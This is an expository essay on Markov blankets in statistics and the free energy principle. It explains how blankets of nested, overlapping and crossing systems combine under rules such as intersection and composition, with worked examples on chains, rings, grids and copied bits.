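# Combining Markov blankets across nested and overlapping systems

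## What it means for a system to have a Markov blanket

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens a system off from everything else. Someone who knows the values of these variables can learn nothing more about the system from the rest of the world. The term comes from statistics. Judea Pearl introduced it in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of random variables with arrows for the dependencies among them (*A free energy principle for a particular physics*, 2019). *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2021) estimates that hardly anyone outside computer science had heard of it before 2012 or 2013. Biologists and philosophers have since used it to define the boundary of a living thing. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) claims that living systems are made of Markov blankets nested within larger ones, from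 organelles to organisms and their surroundings.

A claim like that depends on whether two systems that each have a boundary, such as two cells, also have one as a pair. In one sense they always do, because every set of variables has a Markov blanket, but this is too trivial to settle anything. In stronger senses, the answer depends on how the cells are connected and what we require of a boundary.

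### Conditional independence

X is independent of Y given Z when, for anyone who already knows Z, learning Y changes no prediction about X. In symbols,

$$p(x, y \mid z) = p(x \mid z)\,p(y \mid z), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p(x \mid y, z) = p(x \mid z).$$

X and Y can still be strongly related when Z is unknown. Kirchhoff and colleagues give the example of two pendulums hanging from one movable beam. The pendulums fall into step, so the motion of one is a good guide to the motion of the other. But they affect each other only through the beam, and given the beam's motion they are independent. A blanket therefore separates things that do interact. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) remark in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that two sets of states with no dependence at all are simply two separate systems.

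Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, give a small numerical case. Take three Gaussian variables, one external (η), one in the blanket (b) and one internal (μ), with this precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix):

$$\Pi = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

For Gaussian variables, a zero in this matrix means that the two corresponding variables are independent given the others. Here the entry for η and μ is zero. Inverting the matrix shows that η and μ each have variance 3/4 and that their covariance is 1/4, so their correlation is 1/3. Conditioning on b reduces their covariance by 1/4, to zero.

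### Reading a blanket off a graph

Now suppose six variables in a row, 1–2–3–4–5–6, are coins. Coin 1 is fair, and each later coin copies the one before it with probability 0.9 and shows the opposite face otherwise. Coins 3 and 5 then agree 82% of the time (after two copies or two reversals), so coin 5 is decent evidence about coin 3. But once we know coin 4, coin 5 tells us nothing more about coin 3, because coin 3 matches coin 4 with probability 0.9 whatever coin 5 shows.

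Suppose the system is {2,3}. The joint probability of all six coins is a product,

$$p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_2)\,p(x_4 \mid x_3)\,p(x_5 \mid x_4)\,p(x_6 \mid x_5),$$

and only three of its factors, the second to the fourth, contain $x_2$ or $x_3$. Apart from the system itself, the only variables in those three factors are 1 and 4. Hold everything outside the system fixed and the remaining factors are constants, which cancel. So

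$$p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1, x_4, x_5, x_6) = p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1, x_4),$$

and {1,4} is a Markov blanket of {2,3}. The variables that a blanket screens off on the system's side are the interior, here {2,3}, and those on the far side are the exterior, here {5,6}.

The same argument works on any undirected graph, meaning a set of variables with lines without arrows between some of them. Cohen and Parmentier (2019), in *Two generalizations of Markov blankets*, set out the general form. The distribution is a product of factors, and all the variables within one factor have lines to each other. A set M separates two other sets if every path between them runs through M. This happens exactly when the two sets are independent given M in every distribution of this form. A system's blanket is therefore the set of all its neighbours, which together separate it from the remaining variables. Every neighbour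 is needed, because any left out would still have a direct line to the system.

The words "every distribution" matter a little because a particular distribution can have independences that its graph does not show. If coin 4 matched coin 3 with probability 0.5, however coin 3 landed, coin 4 would carry no information about coin 3, and {1} alone would screen off {2,3} even if the graph had a line between coins 3 and 4.

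In Pearl's own setting the lines are arrows, and the blanket of a variable consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children, and the other parents of those children. Suppose either smoke or a failing battery can set off an alarm, and the two are unrelated. Once the alarm sounds, learning that the battery is healthy makes smoke much more likely. Knowing a shared effect makes its causes dependent, so a blanket that contains the effect must contain the other causes as well. In the chain with all its arrows pointing right, no variable has two parents, so the blanket of {2,3} is still {1,4}.

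### Four things to ask of a blanket

Any set of variables has a trivial Markov blanket consisting of all the other variables. The required independence holds because no variables remain outside the blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues describe early papers on active inference, a theory of perception and action, that split a model's unknowns into three sets and treated the other two sets as the blanket of each. They find it unclear what the notion added there. Any set that contains a blanket and shares no variables with the system is also a blanket, so a system usually has many possible blankets, ranging from its neighbours alone to all the other variables.

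The claim that the pair has a blanket therefore needs a stronger meaning to be worth asserting or denying. It helps to distinguish four stronger requirements, because a combined system can meet one and fail another.

The blanket should be *proper*, which means that it leaves at least one variable in the exterior. The blanket {1,4} of {2,3} is proper because 5 and 6 stay outside it. The pair {2,5} has no proper blanket, even though 2 alone has {1,3} and 5 alone has {4,6}, because the pair's neighbours are 1, 3, 4 and 6, which are all the remaining variables. If 2 and 5 were the two cells, their joint blanket would not separate them from anything. If the chain had eight variables, the same pair would have a proper blanket, with 7 and 8 outside. Whether a system has a proper blanket therefore depends partly on how much of the world the model includes.

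A proper blanket can still include almost everything outside the system, so one might also require it to be *small*. On a large square grid, with each variable joined to the four next to it, a 10 by 10 block of 100 variables has a blanket of 40 neighbours. If the same 100 variables are scattered so that no two touch or share a neighbour, the blanket grows to 400. Most practical uses of blankets in statistics depend on their being small. In an example from Bruineberg and colleagues with 18 hidden variables, a standard approximation for one of them requires averaging over the other 17. Averaging over only the six variables in its blanket gives the same result.

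A system's blanket can sometimes be built from the blankets of its parts. A biologist who has worked out the blanket of each cell, for example, may want to use them to find the blanket of the tissue. In the chain, 2 has the blanket {1,3} and 3 has the blanket {2,4}. Combining these and removing 2 and 3 gives {1,4}, which is the correct blanket for {2,3}. This method always works on a graph, but it can fail for probability distributions when some combinations of values are impossible.

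The remaining requirement is that blanket variables keep *fixed roles*. A membrane takes signals in at some places and sends them out at others, and one might expect a receptor to remain a receptor when its cell joins a group. Conditional independence alone is not enough to state this requirement precisely, and the precise statement also depends on which side of the boundary the blanket lies.

### A blanket outside the system or part of it

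Pearl's definition always places the blanket just outside the system, as the neighbours of {2,3} are outside {2,3}. Such a blanket is an *outer blanket*. A cell's outer blanket would be the layer of fluid against its membrane. But biologists who speak of a cell's blanket mean the membrane itself, which is part of the cell. A blanket like this, made of the system's own outermost variables, is a *surface layer*.

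Cohen and Parmentier describe two boundaries for a set B within all the variables V. The outer boundary is the blanket of B, and the inner boundary is the blanket of V∖B, the variables not in B. A system's surface layer is therefore the outer blanket of everything outside the system. For the system {2,3,4,5}, the variables outside are 1 and 6, whose neighbours are 2 and 5, so {2,5} is the surface layer, {3,4} is the interior, and {1,6} is the exterior. Conversely, the system's outer blanket, {1,6}, is the surface layer of the variables outside it.

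Whether a system has a proper blanket can depend on the convention. The outer blanket of {2,3,4,5} is not proper because it leaves no exterior, but the surface layer is. The reverse is true of {2,3}. Its outer blanket is proper, but both variables have a neighbour outside the system, so the surface layer is the whole system and leaves no interior.

Adding an outer blanket to its interior produces a system, but that system's surface layer is not always the same as the outer blanket. An outer blanket includes every variable that touches the interior, whereas a surface layer includes every variable in the system that touches the outside. For example, the interior {2} has the outer blanket {1,3}, and together they make the system {1,2,3}. The surface layer of this system is only {3}, because 1 has no neighbour outside it.

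Cohen and Parmentier also define a blanket in one direction only. Either 4 or 5 alone is enough to separate {2,3} from {6}. The blanket of {2,3} in the direction of {6} is {4}, the separator nearest to {2,3}, while the blanket of {6} in the direction of {2,3} is {5}. A cell with a neighbour on one side and open fluid on the other may have quite different boundaries towards each.

### Sensory and active states

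The idea that blanket variables have roles comes from the free energy principle, neuroscientist Karl Friston's framework for describing how things that persist must behave. Its proponents argue that a persisting system with a Markov blanket behaves as if it were inferring the state of its surroundings, and that it does this by keeping its variational free energy low. This quantity is an upper bound on how improbable the system's own states are. In the biological interpretation, the blanket is the boundary through which an organism and its surroundings affect each other.

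*Sensory states* are the blanket states that the interior does not influence, and *active states* are the blanket states that the exterior does not influence. Friston and colleagues write this as a set of equations of motion. With external states η, sensory states s, active states a, internal states μ and independent noise ω in each,

$$\begin{aligned} \dot\eta &= f_\eta(\eta, s, a) + \omega_\eta & \qquad \dot s &= f_s(\eta, s, a) + \omega_s \\ \dot a &= f_a(s, a, \mu) + \omega_a & \qquad \dot\mu &= f_\mu(s, a, \mu) + \omega_\mu \end{aligned}$$

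No μ appears in the top row and no η in the bottom row. All other influences are allowed, so sensory states may act directly on the outside world, despite the name. In their picture of a single cell, the sensory states are the membrane and the active states are the actin filaments of the cytoskeleton just beneath it, so the blanket is a surface layer of the cell itself. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) gives a stricter definition, which also requires the exterior to affect the sensory states and the sensory states to affect the interior. Likewise, the interior must affect the active states, and the active states must affect the exterior.

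Sensory and active roles depend on the direction of influence, which a plain line doesn't show. If all the arrows of the chain point right, then for the interior {3}, with outer blanket {2,4}, variable 2 is sensory and 4 is active. For the interior {5}, with outer blanket {4,6}, variable 4 is sensory, so its role depends on which interior is chosen. Bruineberg and colleagues therefore object to using blankets to discover where an organism ends, since one has to label something as internal before there is any blanket to find. They also show that papers disagree about the other parents of a system's children. Some count them as active, some sort them by whether the exterior influences them, and some leave them out. Bruineberg and colleagues propose separating "Pearl blankets", which are features of a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be boundaries in the world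 and need assumptions beyond the mathematics. This diagnosis seems fair, since the first three demands make sense for a Pearl blanket and the demand for fixed roles is the one that brings in the extra assumptions.

Roles and screening-off do not automatically go together either. *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020) found that a system can satisfy either of two blanket conditions from papers on the principle without satisfying the other. Friston and colleagues derive conditional independence from the missing influences, but they restrict how the system's states circulate and set aside cases in which non-zero terms happen to cancel. In *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), Da Costa now holds that the proper definition concerns paths, the whole histories of the variables over a stretch of time, rather than their values at one moment.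 A system with a blanket over paths often has one over momentary states too. This is conjectured to hold for all sufficiently large and nonlinear systems, but has been only partly proved.

When two adjacent cells are treated as one system, some of their receptors change roles. A receptor that responds only to the neighbouring cell is sensory for its own cell but interior to the pair, because it touches nothing outside the pair. A receptor that responds to both the neighbour's secretions and the surrounding fluid stays in the pair's surface layer, but it is no longer sensory because the pair's own interior now influences it.

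## Blankets of unions and intersections

Two blankets are simple to combine on a graph. Whether they combine as simply in a probability distribution depends on which independences follow from others. Statisticians have reduced most of that question to a few rules.

### Rules for reasoning about independence

$X \perp Y \mid Z$ means that X is independent of Y given Z. Two of the rules for conditional independence are obvious. X and Y can trade places, and if X is independent of several variables together, it is independent of each one. The arguments here rely mainly on the other four rules.

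| Rule | Statement | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weak union | If $X \perp Y,W \mid Z$, then $X \perp Y \mid Z,W$ | Learning one irrelevant fact does not make another relevant, if the two were irrelevant together. |
| Contraction | If $X \perp Y \mid Z$ and $X \perp W \mid Z,Y$, then $X \perp Y,W \mid Z$ | If Y is irrelevant, and W is irrelevant once Y is known, the two are irrelevant together. |
| Intersection | If $X \perp Y \mid Z,W$ and $X \perp W \mid Z,Y$, then $X \perp Y,W \mid Z$ | If each of two facts is irrelevant once the other is known, the two are irrelevant together. |
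| Composition | If $X \perp Y \mid Z$ and $X \perp W \mid Z$, then $X \perp Y,W \mid Z$ | Facts that are irrelevant one at a time are irrelevant together. |

Weak union and contraction hold in every distribution. They go back to Dawid's *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory* (1979), which built a framework for much of statistical inference on simple properties like these. In *GRAPHOIDS* (2022, first published in 1985), Pearl and Paz added intersection and coined the name "graphoid" for any relation that obeys it and Dawid's rules. Pearl, Geiger and Verma explain in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (1989) that separation in a graph also obeys all of these rules.

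Intersection holds in every positive distribution, meaning one in which no combination of values has probability zero. When Z is fixed, changing y alone doesn't change the probabilities of X given the pair of values (y, w), because $X \perp Y \mid Z,W$. Changing w alone doesn't change them either, because $X \perp W \mid Z,Y$. In a positive distribution every pair is possible, so any pair can be reached from any other by changing y and then w. The probabilities of X are therefore the same for all pairs, and X is independent of Y and W together given Z. *Conditional independence*, a set of course notes from the University of Oxford, proves the same result by comparing two factorisations of the distribution, and states that the rule generally fails without positivity.

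Composition looks the most innocent of the four, and it can fail even in a positive distribution.

### The union and the intersection of two systems

Let the systems $A_1$ and $A_2$ have outer blankets $B_1$ and $B_2$ and exteriors $E_1$ and $E_2$. Every variable then has one of three positions relative to each system: in it, in its blanket, or in its exterior. In a positive distribution, the union $A_1 \cup A_2$ has

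$$\text{blanket } (B_1 \cup B_2) \setminus (A_1 \cup A_2), \qquad \text{exterior } E_1 \cap E_2,$$

and the intersection $A_1 \cap A_2$ has

$$\text{blanket } (A_1 \cap B_2) \cup (B_1 \cap A_2) \cup (B_1 \cap B_2), \qquad \text{exterior } E_1 \cup E_2.$$

The formulas are easier to remember as a table. Each cell gives a variable's position relative to the union, then relative to the intersection.

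| | in $A_2$ | in $B_2$ | in $E_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **in $A_1$** | system, system | system, blanket | system, exterior |
| **in $B_1$** | system, blanket | blanket, blanket | blanket, exterior |
| **in $E_1$** | system, exterior | blanket, exterior | exterior, exterior |

Of a variable's two original positions, the union always takes the one further in and the intersection the one further out.

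For the proof, write $B$ for the claimed blanket of the union and $E$ for $E_1 \cap E_2$. We start from $A_1 \perp E_1 \mid B_1$. Since E is part of $E_1$, weak union allows us to move the rest of $E_1$ behind the bar. The variables behind the bar are then all those outside $A_1$ and E, so

$$A_1 \perp E \mid B \cup (A_2 \setminus A_1).$$

The same step for the other system gives $A_2 \perp E \mid B \cup (A_1 \setminus A_2)$. The two systems may overlap, so we use weak union once more to move their shared members behind the bar:

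$$(A_2 \setminus A_1) \perp E \mid B \cup A_1.$$

These two displayed statements are the premises of the intersection rule with $E$ as its $X$, so the rule gives $(A_1 \cup A_2) \perp E \mid B$.

The result for the intersection follows from the one just proved for the union. If $B_1$ screens $A_1$ off from $E_1$, it also screens $E_1$ off from $A_1$, so we can treat the exteriors as the systems. Then $E_1 \cup E_2$ has the blanket $(B_1 \cup B_2) \setminus (E_1 \cup E_2)$ and the exterior $A_1 \cap A_2$. Swapping system and exterior again, $A_1 \cap A_2$ has the same blanket and the exterior $E_1 \cup E_2$. Each variable in this blanket is in at least one of $B_1$ and $B_2$ and in neither exterior, so it must be in both blankets, or in one blanket and the other system, which gives the formula above.

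In the chain of six coins, {2,3} has the blanket {1,4} and the exterior {5,6}, as before, and {3,4} has the blanket {2,5} and the exterior {1,6}. For the union {2,3,4}, the formula gives the blanket {1,5} and the exterior {6}. For the intersection {3}, it gives the blanket {2,4} and the exterior {1,5,6}. Both results agree with the graph.

Liu and Liu (2018) prove the union formula for the blankets of several target variables and need only a local version of the intersection rule. When $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the same system with two different blankets, $B_1$ and $B_2$, the intersection formula makes $B_1 \cap B_2$ a blanket as well. In a positive distribution, repeatedly intersecting a system's blankets therefore leaves a single smallest one.

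### What the formulas leave slack

In a positive distribution, the formulas always give a blanket, but it may be larger than necessary. If the ends of the chain are joined to make a ring of six, the overlapping systems {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} have blankets {4,6} and {2,6}. For their intersection {3}, the formula gives {2,4,6}, although 6 is not adjacent to 3 and {2,4} is enough. The formula includes 6 because it is adjacent to both systems, at 1 and 5, the ends farthest from their overlap. On a graph, the union formula adds no unnecessary variables, because a variable outside the union is adjacent to it exactly when it is adjacent to at least one of the two systems.

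If the blanket is a surface layer, as a membrane is, the redundant variables appear in the formula for the union instead. The proof doesn't depend on which side of the boundary the blanket belongs to, so the formulas still hold when each cell consists of an interior and a surface. Suppose a chain of eight variables contains the cell {2,3,4}, with surface {2,4}, and its neighbour {5,6,7}, with surface {5,7}. The formula keeps all four surface variables in the boundary of the pair. But {2,7} is enough, because 4 and 5 touch only each other's cells, like the receptor that responds only to the neighbouring cell. A biologist who applies the formula to membranes will get a valid boundary that includes some redundant membrane, and should then drop whatever no longer touches the outside.

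In general, no other argument could derive more from the two blankets than the proof did. In *Logical and Algorithmic Properties of Conditional Independence and Graphical Models*, Geiger and Pearl (1993) studied "saturated" statements of conditional independence, in which the two sides and the conditioning set together make up all the variables. The statement that a blanket separates its system from the exterior is saturated. Geiger and Pearl proved that in positive distributions, every saturated statement that follows from a given list of others, apart from trivial statements with an empty side, can be derived by symmetry, weak union and intersection, which are the rules the proof used.

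They also showed that the derivable statements are exactly the separations in a graph that joins every two variables unless some statement on the list puts them on opposite sides. So for whole-system blankets in a positive distribution, we can tell whether a statement is derivable by checking whether the blanket blocks every path between the two sides.

### A pair with nothing outside it

The union formula always gives a blanket, but not always a proper one. In the ring of six, {1,2} has the blanket {3,6} and the exterior {4,5}, while {4,5} has the same blanket and the exterior {1,2}. Both systems therefore have proper blankets. Their union also has the blanket {3,6}, but it has no exterior, because each system's exterior contained only the members of the other.

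The ring can have a positive distribution and the formula is correct, but the formula gives only the trivial blanket because no variable lies in both systems' exteriors. In a ring of nine with systems {1,2} and {5,6}, variable 8 lies in both exteriors because it is adjacent to neither system.

The formula applies again each time a system joins, so the exterior of the group is the set of variables that lie in every member's exterior. Adding a member can shrink this set but never enlarge it. A large group therefore has a proper blanket exactly when at least one variable lies in every member's exterior, and there may be no such variable even if each member's own blanket is small and proper.

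### Copies of the same variable

Now let three variables be copies of one fair bit, so that all three are 0 or all three are 1. Once we know copy 2, copy 3 adds no information about copy 1, so {1} has the blanket {2} and the exterior {3}. Likewise, {2} has the blanket {1} and the exterior {3}. For the union {1, 2}, combining these blankets and deleting the members leaves the empty set. An empty blanket would mean that copies 1 and 2 are independent of copy 3, but they determine it. Their mutual information with copy 3, which measures how much knowing one side reduces uncertainty about the other, is 1 bit, the maximum for a fair bit.

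The intersection rule fails here. Its proof relies on moving from one pair of values to another by changing one value at a time, but the only possible pairs for copies 1 and 2 are (0,0) and (1,1), so both values must change at once.

This picture also shows that the intersection rule can hold without positivity. Suppose copy 2 sometimes turns a 1 into a 0 but never a 0 into a 1. The pair (0,1) is still impossible, but one can now go from (0,0) to (1,0) to (1,1), so the rule holds for these two variables and any third. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence*, gives the general condition, which he calls the Gács–Körner criterion. It uses a diagram with a line between a value of one variable and a value of the other whenever the two can occur together. If the diagram is connected, the rule holds.

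If the diagram falls into several pieces, both variables reveal which piece they are in, and the rule can fail because of this shared information. Boege shows that for three binary variables, it fails only when the two variables being conditioned on are exact copies or exact opposites. The third variable can be a noisy reading of them. When variables can take more values, the rule can fail even if the first two don't determine each other. Suppose two variables take values from 1 to 4, always both odd or both even but otherwise independent, and a third indicates "odd" or "even" correctly 90% of the time. Once either number is known, the other adds no information about the third variable, yet the two together are informative about it.

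*Causal inference in degenerate systems* (2017) shows that a little noise on duplicated variables restores a unique smallest blanket. This supports the formulas, but near-duplicates are still dangerous in practice. Suppose bit 1 is fair and bits 2 and 3 each copy it, with one error in a thousand. Every combination is now possible. The theorem holds because bits 1 and 3 are no longer quite independent given bit 2, so bit 2 alone is not an exact blanket for bit 3. But bits 1 and 3 share only about 0.009 bits of information given bit 2, while the pair {1,2} shares 0.99 bits with bit 3. In a hundred observations, there is about a 90% chance that bits 1 and 2 agree every time, and no test on such a sample could find the remaining dependence. A researcher would then accept {1} and {2} as two blankets for bit 3 and combine them into an empty one, which misses nearly all the information about bit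 3.

Redundancy also makes the blanket of a single system ambiguous. Copy 3 of the exact bit has two smallest blankets, {1} and {2}, whose intersection is empty and screens off nothing. Statnikov, Lytkin and colleagues (2013), in *Algorithms for Discovery of Multiple Markov Boundaries*, developed methods for finding the alternative blankets in cases like this.

Copies do no harm for a large class of pairs. If $A_1$ lies entirely in the exterior of $A_2$, the union formula holds in every distribution, positive or not. The proof starts from $A_2 \perp E_2 \mid B_2$. The set $E_2$ contains $A_1$ and $E$, and anything else in it belongs to the claimed blanket $B$. Weak union moves that remainder into the conditioning set, which gives $A_2 \perp A_1 \cup E \mid B$, and so $A_2 \perp E \mid B$. As before, $A_1 \perp E \mid B \cup A_2$. Contraction combines these two statements into $(A_1 \cup A_2)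 \perp E \mid B$, without the intersection rule. The argument does not apply to the copied bits because each of the two systems is the other's blanket. The union formula is therefore safe for two cells at a distance, and positivity matters when they touch or overlap.

### Boundaries against one chosen outsider

Cohen and Parmentier define a boundary in the direction of a chosen set, which only has to shield a system from that set. A physiologist, for example, might ask whether anything shields a tissue from a particular hormone, without caring about the rest of the body. This requirement is weaker than that of a full blanket, but it is less easily preserved when boundaries are combined.

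In one example, two bits are independent and fair, and the outsider is their XOR (1 if they differ, 0 if they agree), flipped with probability 0.1. The distribution is positive, since four of the eight combinations have probability 0.225 and the other four have probability 0.025. Either bit alone gives no information about the outsider, because the other bit makes the outsider equally likely to be 0 or 1. The empty set therefore shields each bit from the outsider, but it does not shield the pair. Someone who knows both bits can predict the outsider correctly 90% of the time, and the pair carries 0.53 bits of information about it.

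This does not contradict the union formula, because bit 1 has no proper blanket here. Given the outsider, bit 2 is informative about bit 1, and given bit 2, so is the outsider. The full blanket of bit 1 therefore contains both other variables and leaves no exterior. We missed the dependence between bit 1 and the outsider because we looked at them without considering bit 2.

Composition is the rule that fails. Boege points out that it can fail even in positive distributions, where every combination of values is possible, so requiring that enough combinations be possible does not guarantee it. Composition does hold for Gaussian variables, and *Causal Razors* (2023) accordingly classes linear Gaussian distributions as compositional graphoids. A model that assumes Gaussian variables therefore cannot represent a group whose members are individually uninformative about an outsider but jointly informative,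 whether or not such groups are common in nature.

Even composition helps only if the same set shields both systems. In the earlier example, either smoke or a failing battery can set off an alarm. Suppose a neighbour also telephones when she hears it. Smoke is independent of the battery without conditioning on anything, and the call is independent of the battery given the alarm. Combining these two shields gives the alarm, which fails to shield the pair because, once the alarm has sounded, smoke is evidence that the battery is fine. The empty set also fails, because the call is evidence about the battery. Smoke and the call together therefore have no shield from the battery among the remaining variables, although each has one separately. The same happens if all the variables are Gaussian.

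On an undirected graph, by contrast, shields always combine. Any path from the pair to the outsider has a last member of the pair on it, and after that member the path must cross the shield of a system containing it. The crossing point is outside the pair, so the path stays blocked when the pair's own members are removed from the combined shield. Distributions can depart from this pattern in many ways. Geiger and Pearl report a theorem by Studený that no finite list of rules of this form captures everything that follows from conditional independence statements in general. Whole-system blankets have a tidy theory because the statements that define them include every variable.

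The copied bit and the XOR are opposite kinds of failure, and the sign of their interaction information distinguishes them. Boege uses this quantity, which is the information that two variables share minus the information that they share once a third is known. The intersection rule holds for the three variables if it is zero or negative, and composition holds if it is zero or positive. For the three copies it is +1 bit, because copies 1 and 3 share a whole bit, but none once copy 2 is known. This kind of redundancy among the parts can cause failures for full blankets. For the XOR it is −0.53 bits, because the first bit and the outsider share nothing until the second bit is known. This is synergy, which can cause failures for boundaries against a chosen outsider.

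### How large a combined blanket can be

A group's blanket would be of little use if it grew much faster than the group. In a positive distribution this cannot happen, because the smallest blankets of the union and the intersection together contain no more variables than those of the two original systems:

$$|B(A_1 \cup A_2)| + |B(A_1 \cap A_2)| \le |B(A_1)| + |B(A_2)|,$$

where $B(A)$ is the smallest blanket of A. Mathematicians call a function with this property submodular.

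The inequality follows from counting positions. Each variable has two positions, one relative to each system. Its position relative to the union is the one further in, and its position relative to the intersection is the other. The total number of "blanket" entries therefore does not change, so the blankets given by the formulas have the same combined size as the original two. The smallest blankets can be smaller than these but not larger, which gives the inequality. In the chain, the systems {2,3} and {3,4} have two blanket variables each, and so do their union and intersection, so both sides are 4. In the ring of six, {1,2,3} and {3,4,5} also have two each, but their union needs only {6} and their intersection only {2,4}, so the total falls to 3.

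The bound can fail without positivity. Suppose two variables both record whether the number of heads among ten independent fair coins is odd or even. Each record has the other as its blanket. The pair depends on every coin, because the parity stays uncertain until the last coin is known, so the pair's blanket is all ten coins. With a thousand coins, the pair's blanket would have a thousand variables, although the sizes of the two individual blankets would still sum to two.

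When systems do not overlap, their intersection is empty and needs no blanket, so the bound reduces to the statement that a group's blanket is no larger than its members' blankets put together. The bound also implies that adding a variable to a group enlarges the blanket by no more than adding it to a smaller group inside that one. This follows from applying the bound to the larger group and to the smaller group plus the new variable. On a square grid, a variable on its own has a blanket of four variables. If it joins the end of a row, the row's blanket grows by only two, because the variable brings three new neighbours and stops being a neighbour itself.

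Suppose two groups have the smallest blanket possible among all groups that contain a given cell and leave a given outsider in their exterior. Then their union and their intersection have blankets of that same size. Both also contain the cell and leave the outsider in their exterior, so neither can have a blanket smaller than the minimum. The bound limits the total size of their two blankets to twice the minimum, so each must be exactly the minimum size.

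A large group's blanket can be small or large compared with the group, depending on how the variables are connected. On the grid, a 100 by 100 block has a hundred times as many members as the 10 by 10 block described earlier, but its blanket is only ten times as large, at 400. In a large branching tree where each variable has three neighbours, a connected group of n variables away from the tree's edge has a blanket of n + 2, so a group of 10,000 has a blanket of 10,002. Both blankets are well below the bound, since the members' separate blankets add up to 40,000 on the grid and 30,000 in the tree.

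The bound also doesn't guarantee that a union has an exterior. An example is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 variables whose opposite edges are joined, with columns numbered x and rows numbered y. The variables for which x + 2y is a multiple of five make up 200,000 of the million, and every other variable touches exactly one of them. Each of the 200,000 has a blanket of four variables and an exterior of 999,995. Their union has a blanket of 800,000, the most the bound allows, which leaves no exterior.

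## Nested boundaries and boundaries that cross

The union and intersection formulas apply to any two systems, however they overlap. Kirchhoff and colleagues describe nested systems, with organelles inside cells and cells inside organisms.

Two sets of variables are *nested* if one contains the other, *disjoint* if they share nothing, and *crossing* if they overlap and neither contains the other. In the chain 1–2–3–4–5–6, {3,4} is nested in {2,3,4,5}, while {2,3} and {3,4} cross. A *hierarchy* is a family of sets in which no two cross. The sets in it that contain a given variable each fit inside the next larger one, like an organelle, its cell and its organism, so the family forms a tree. Six variables have 63 non-empty subsets, but a hierarchy can include at most eleven of them (2n − 1 for n variables).

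### Parts at the surface of the whole

Suppose the organism is {2,3,4,5}, with outer blanket {1,6}. The organism's part {3,4} has the blanket {2,5}, which lies entirely inside the organism. Its part {2,3} has the blanket {1,4}, which includes variable 1, a member of the outer blanket that is outside the organism. Similarly, a cell deep in the body touches only other parts of the body, but a cell at the surface also touches the surroundings.

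In general, every variable in a part's blanket belongs to either the whole or the whole's blanket. On a graph, this follows because any neighbour of the part is either in the whole or just outside it. The part's blanket stays inside the whole exactly when the part contains none of the whole's surface layer. In a 10 by 10 block on a large grid, 36 of the 100 variables are in the surface layer, so a part must avoid all 36 for its blanket to stay inside the block.

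The rule also holds for distributions. Let the whole W have the blanket B and the exterior E, and let A be a part of W. Weak union allows us to move the rest of W behind the bar in $W \perp E \mid B$, which gives

$$A \perp E \mid B \cup (W \setminus A).$$

So in every distribution, A has at least one blanket inside W ∪ B. In a positive distribution, its smallest blanket lies there, because the intersection of two blankets of A is also a blanket of A. Without positivity, A can also have a smallest blanket outside W ∪ B. For example, if four variables are copies of one random bit, {3} is a blanket of {1,2}, but {4} is a smallest blanket of {1}.

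The same algebra shows that E is in the exterior of A. So if a whole has a proper blanket, each of its parts does too, but a group may lack one even when all its members have one.

The overlap between the two boundaries is easier to see with surface layers. A variable in A that touches the outside of W also touches the outside of A, so any part of A that is in the organism's surface layer is also in A's own. For example, the outward-facing membrane of a surface cell belongs to the boundaries of both the cell and the organism. Nested systems can therefore share parts of their boundaries.

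### Separators that cut each other in two

Boundaries can cross when four variables are joined in a ring, 1–2–3–4–1. The set {1,3} separates 2 from 4, and the set {2,4} separates 1 from 3, so each set has its two members on opposite sides of the other. Both boundaries are valid because the corresponding conditional independences hold in every distribution that is Markov with respect to the ring.

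The systems inside these boundaries need not cross. The outer blanket of {2} is {1,3}, and the outer blanket of {1} is {2,4}, but {1} and {2} are disjoint. A hierarchy of systems can therefore have blankets that cross one another.

Carmeli, Kenig and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently enumerating minimal triangulations*, give the general definitions. A *minimal separator* is a set that separates some pair of variables but would no longer separate them if any member were removed. A minimal separator S *crosses* another, T, if S separates two members of T. Not every blanket is a minimal separator. In the chain, {1,4} is the blanket of {2,3}, but 4 alone separates {2,3} from {5,6}. If we join the ends of the chain into a ring, {1,4} becomes a minimal separator.

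Crossing is mutual, meaning that if S crosses T, then T crosses S. Suppose T is a minimal separator of u and v, and S separates two members of T. Removing T leaves u and v in different connected pieces. Every member of T has a neighbor in both pieces, since otherwise T would still separate u and v without it. So the two members that S separates are joined by one path through u's piece and another through v's piece. S must block both paths, so it has a member in each piece, and T separates those members.

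### Why one tree cannot hold both

Cutting the ring of four at {1,3} produces two overlapping regions, {1,2,3} and {1,3,4}. A further cut would have to divide one of these regions, but neither contains both 2 and 4, so {2,4} cannot be the next cut. Starting with {2,4} instead produces {1,2,4} and {2,3,4}, neither of which contains both 1 and 3.

Any tree of overlapping regions has the same limitation. If we cut one link, every other link lies entirely on one side of the cut, and so do the variables its two regions share. Separators from the same tree therefore never cross.

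The converse is also true if we record which variables go on which side. A *separation* divides the variables into two sides that overlap in a separator, with no line joining a variable found only on one side to a variable found only on the other. Two separations are nested if we can label their sides so that one's first side lies inside the other's first side, and its second side contains the other's second side. Otherwise they cross. Bourneuf and Planken (2025) state the standard result in *A Structural Linear-Time Algorithm for Computing the Tutte Decomposition* that a set of separations comes from a tree exactly when no two cross, and that this tree is unique. The sides matter because two separations can cross even when they have the same separator. If removing the separator leaves four pieces, A, B, C and D, one separation might group them as AB and CD, and the other as AC and BD.

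This result gives a reason to prefer surface layers for a hierarchy. The surface layer of a system A corresponds to a separation whose first side is A and whose second side is A's surface plus everything outside A. If A and A′ are disjoint, each lies inside the second side of the other's separation. If A is part of W, then the second side of W's separation lies inside the second side of A's, because any part of W's surface that lies in A is also part of A's surface. So the surface layers of a hierarchy never cross in this sense, and one tree can represent them all.

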